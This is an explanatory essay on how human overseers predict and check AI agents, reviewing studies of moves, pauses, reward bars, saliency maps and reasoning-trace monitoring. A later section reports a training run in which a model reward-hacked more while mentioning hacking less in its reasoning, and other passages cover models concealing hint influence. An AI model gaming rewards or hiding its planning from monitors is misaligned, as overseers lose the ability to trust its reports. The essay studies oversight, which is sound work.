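The table is good evidence that people estimate how much thought a puzzle requires and compare that with the length of the pause. It does not show that their conclusions are right. The experimenters chose the pauses and Alex was fictional, so judgements about whether Alex had daydreamed or remembered something had no correct answers. Participants also saw each puzzle for ten seconds before its video, and two warm-up videos showed them how fast Alex usually thinks. An overseer may not have this help.

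Many participants said they had imagined solving the puzzles themselves. Tenenbaum and Jara-Ettinger ask whether this biases people's judgements, since a slow solver might expect everyone else to be slow. The problem is worse with a trained agent, because it may plan in a completely different way from the observer. A person who imagines working through one chain of obstacles will misjudge a network that extends routes for every box at once. The Sokoban network also runs the same number of ticks before every step, so an observer can't tell how hard it is planning from the time between its steps.

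### Predicting a trained agent's next move

One direct way to test whether people understand an agent is to ask them what it will do next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people with no background in AI this way. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack an object in one of four quadrants, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. People predicted 14 decisions in a row and saw the agent's choice after each prediction.

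One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw the game with reward bars, which break the agent's expected score for each action into its parts. For example, the bars for an attack might show 120 points for destroying an enemy fort and -30 for damage to friends, for a total of 90. A fourth group saw the game with both maps and bars. The explanations appeared only after each prediction, so they could help with later predictions but not the current one.

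Accuracy depended more on the decision than on the explanation. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw only the game predicted the agent's choice correctly. On three others, no group did better than guessing. In one of these, 77% of people were wrong, often because they expected the agent to attack a weak tank or one that threatened a friend. It instead attacked an enemy fort elsewhere that was worth more points. People did not become more accurate over the 14 decisions.

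On three more decisions, people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Anderson and colleagues blame the amount of information. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Yet the same people later wrote the best descriptions of how the agent worked, significantly better than those of the group that saw only the game. An overseer can therefore understand an agent better in general and still fail to predict its next action.

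The reward bars also showed a fault that was not visible in the agent's moves. The agent predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. After training, its behaviour looked normal because it attacked friends only when it had no alternative. Eight people noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

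Prediction is harder when the agent has more options. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) used four-in-a-row on a 36-square board, the same size as in the human experiments. Its 86 participants watched an agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another. Some saw the agent's scores for each square in one or more kinds of chart, and others saw no explanation. On the four predictions, 10 (12%), 3 (3%), 3 (3%) and 80 (93%) people named the right square. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The average of 28% is a poor summary because accuracy ranged from chance on two moves to 93% on another.

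Koujalgi and colleagues argue that counting only exact answers hides how close people came. One of their alternatives is

loss = agent's value for its own choice − agent's value for the predicted move

In four-in-a-row, a square's value is the agent's estimated percentage of wins minus its estimated percentage of losses. If the agent's choice is worth 40 and the square a person predicted is worth 38, the prediction is off by only 2 points. The researchers also graded people by how highly the agent ranked the square each person named. Under this grading, most people did well on the two moves that almost everyone had failed to predict, because they had named squares that the agent also rated highly.

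Giving partial credit is a fairer way to test whether people understand what the agent values. The results are less reassuring for an overseer who must decide whether to allow a particular move, because two squares that the agent rates almost equally may lead to very different games. Even with this scoring, the groups given different explanations differed reliably on only one of the four predictions.

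The kind of explanation also mattered in other experiments. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people who saw object saliency maps for a Pac-Man agent predicted its behaviour no better than people who saw ordinary screenshots. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that reward bars substantially helped people identify what agents preferred in two games. The bars probably helped more because they show the values the agent uses to choose, whereas a saliency map shows what affects a choice but not how. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) criticises researchers for often using saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. It proposes changing the game in ways that would alter the agent's behaviour if the explanation were right.

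### From one answer to another

Overseers can't watch everything an agent does, so they also have to guess from a few examples where it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses using questions from 79 tasks. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different one correctly, and revised the estimate.

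For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but a small language model trained on the guesses could predict fairly well which pairs would lead them to change it. It predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then used this small model to stand in for people and checked its expectations against eight language models' real answers. For each question, the score was

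score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the language model answers correctly and 0 if not, and b is the estimated human belief that it will be correct. A larger α increases the penalty for misplaced trust. The researchers then rescaled the average so that perfect expectations score 1. An observer who always gave the model a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5, whatever α is.

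With α at 1, the larger models generally scored better, and GPT-4 scored highest at 0.569. With α at 99, which suits a person who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it is right, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so GPT-4's result implies that people would have given it a little over a 60% chance of answering those correctly.

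All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at this setting, so the ranking rests on small differences. The finding that expected human trust was too high for every model on the questions it failed is more robust. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a football team became more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identical question, which it got wrong. These models are now old, and people may have learned to expect such gaps. Each person also saw only one answer before revising their estimate. An overseer may see hundreds, which should help only if they resemble the cases where the model fails.

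### Reading what a model writes

Written reasoning could spare an overseer much of this guesswork, because it appears before the action and names the options. There is also reason to expect it to contain real plans, because a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before writing the next piece of text. In a long calculation, the model can use what it has already written as memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore see monitoring this text as an opportunity for AI safety, but in *Chain of thought monitorability* they call the opportunity "new and fragile".

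For this to work, people must be able to tell which parts of the text matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces from two open models that had solved simple arithmetic problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, picking the influential sentence from four options each time. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential one.

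People chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no reliable difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. People scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but 21%, below chance, on those from Qwen3-32B.

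One question shows why the task is so hard. In it, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might expect it to depend on the sentence that restates the problem. Without the "Hmm" remark, the model began to say what it should find first.

In this example, removing the remark changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed the calculation or the answer. The problems were easy for the models, and a reader could misjudge the links between sentences while still understanding how the model got its answer. So although Levy and colleagues show that people are bad at judging how one sentence affects another, people might still notice a plan to do something harmful if a model stated it openly.

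Other experiments test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and compared the resulting answers with ordinary ones, across 45,000 responses. The hints influenced the answers, but the models did not report this influence. Ericsson and Simon had a similar reason to prefer what people say during a task to what they say about it afterwards. An overseer should give more weight to the reasoning a model wrote than to its later explanation of its answer.

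Some parts of a model's written reasoning affect its choice more than others. When models played four-in-a-row, deleting deep lines of play from their reasoning hardly changed their moves. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that some traces continue after the model has settled on its answer. The probability of that answer jumps at one step, and the text after that step is largely redundant. A careful justification near the end of a trace may therefore have had no part in the decision.

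A right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning either, as Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe player showed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines this with artificial school mathematics problems in which every quantity and dependency is known, so a program can check each reasoning trace and identify why any invalid ones fail. This is rarely possible when a model plans in the real world.

Companies could summarise traces to make them easier to read, but readers may feel that a summary has fewer gaps even though it leaves more out. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked people to rate whether reasoning was free of major gaps. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 got a median rating of 3.33, while summaries and later explanations of the same traces got more than 4.

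### What happened when training acted on the reasoning

An analysis in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) shows how easily a trace can lose its value. It estimated the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. It looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the measurements in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

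Over the course of training, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who monitored only these words would have thought that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The drop in hacking-related words therefore greatly exaggerated the change in what the model mentioned, and it wrongly suggested that the model was hacking less.

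In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The size of the effect and how well it generalises are less certain, because Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

Avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep traces informative. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded a model only for solving Countdown puzzles, it gradually stopped writing down why it had abandoned an attempt. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, according to a benchmark created after the model was released. Developers may therefore release a model before anyone has measured how far its written reasoning can be trusted.

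People who read a model's reasoning traces also miss anything it works out without writing down. GPT-OSS-120B could complete most of Vankov and colleagues' tasks this way. The longer the tasks a model can complete without writing, the more of its planning these readers will miss.

### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | The likely goal | Several plans can produce the same moves, and a good but unfamiliar move can look like a mistake | Very little to record, but the agent has already acted |
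| Pauses | Roughly how much thought a move took | Hard thinking, distraction and a forgotten plan can all cause a long pause, and some agents never pause | Very little to record, but the observer must know the agent's usual speed |
| Written reasoning | The options a model considers and its reasons for choosing among them | A model may ignore what it wrote, leave out what matters or describe the situation wrongly | Time to read it, and care not to train the model to hide things |
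| Internal readings | Plans that the agent has neither written down nor acted on | The agent may not use the information, or a later layer may overrule it | Access to the network and specialist work to interpret it |

If a developer shares neither an agent's reasoning nor its internal activity, overseers can judge its plan only from its moves and pauses. These are most useful when actions are reversible, as in Rush Hour, because an overseer can watch several moves to work out the plan and then undo them. In Sokoban, some pushes can't be undone, so the first push that reveals the plan may already have made the puzzle unsolvable.

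Written reasoning is better suited to irreversible actions, because the overseer can read it before the agent acts. It is also the only one of the four that an untrained person can read directly. But its reliability depends on how the developer trained the model, and the overseer usually can't check that from the text.

Researchers can take internal readings, such as those from the path channels in Sokoban, without the agent putting anything into words. Reward bars need less interpretation than a probe, because the researchers designed the agent to calculate each part of its score separately. They have to make that choice before training, and the bars show what the agent expects to gain but not the sequence of moves it plans to make.

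Supervisors can also use one kind of evidence to check another. Google could tell that the model was hiding shortcuts only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Using several sources helps most when they can fail independently. A summary of a trace, for example, adds little protection if the trace itself left out the plan.
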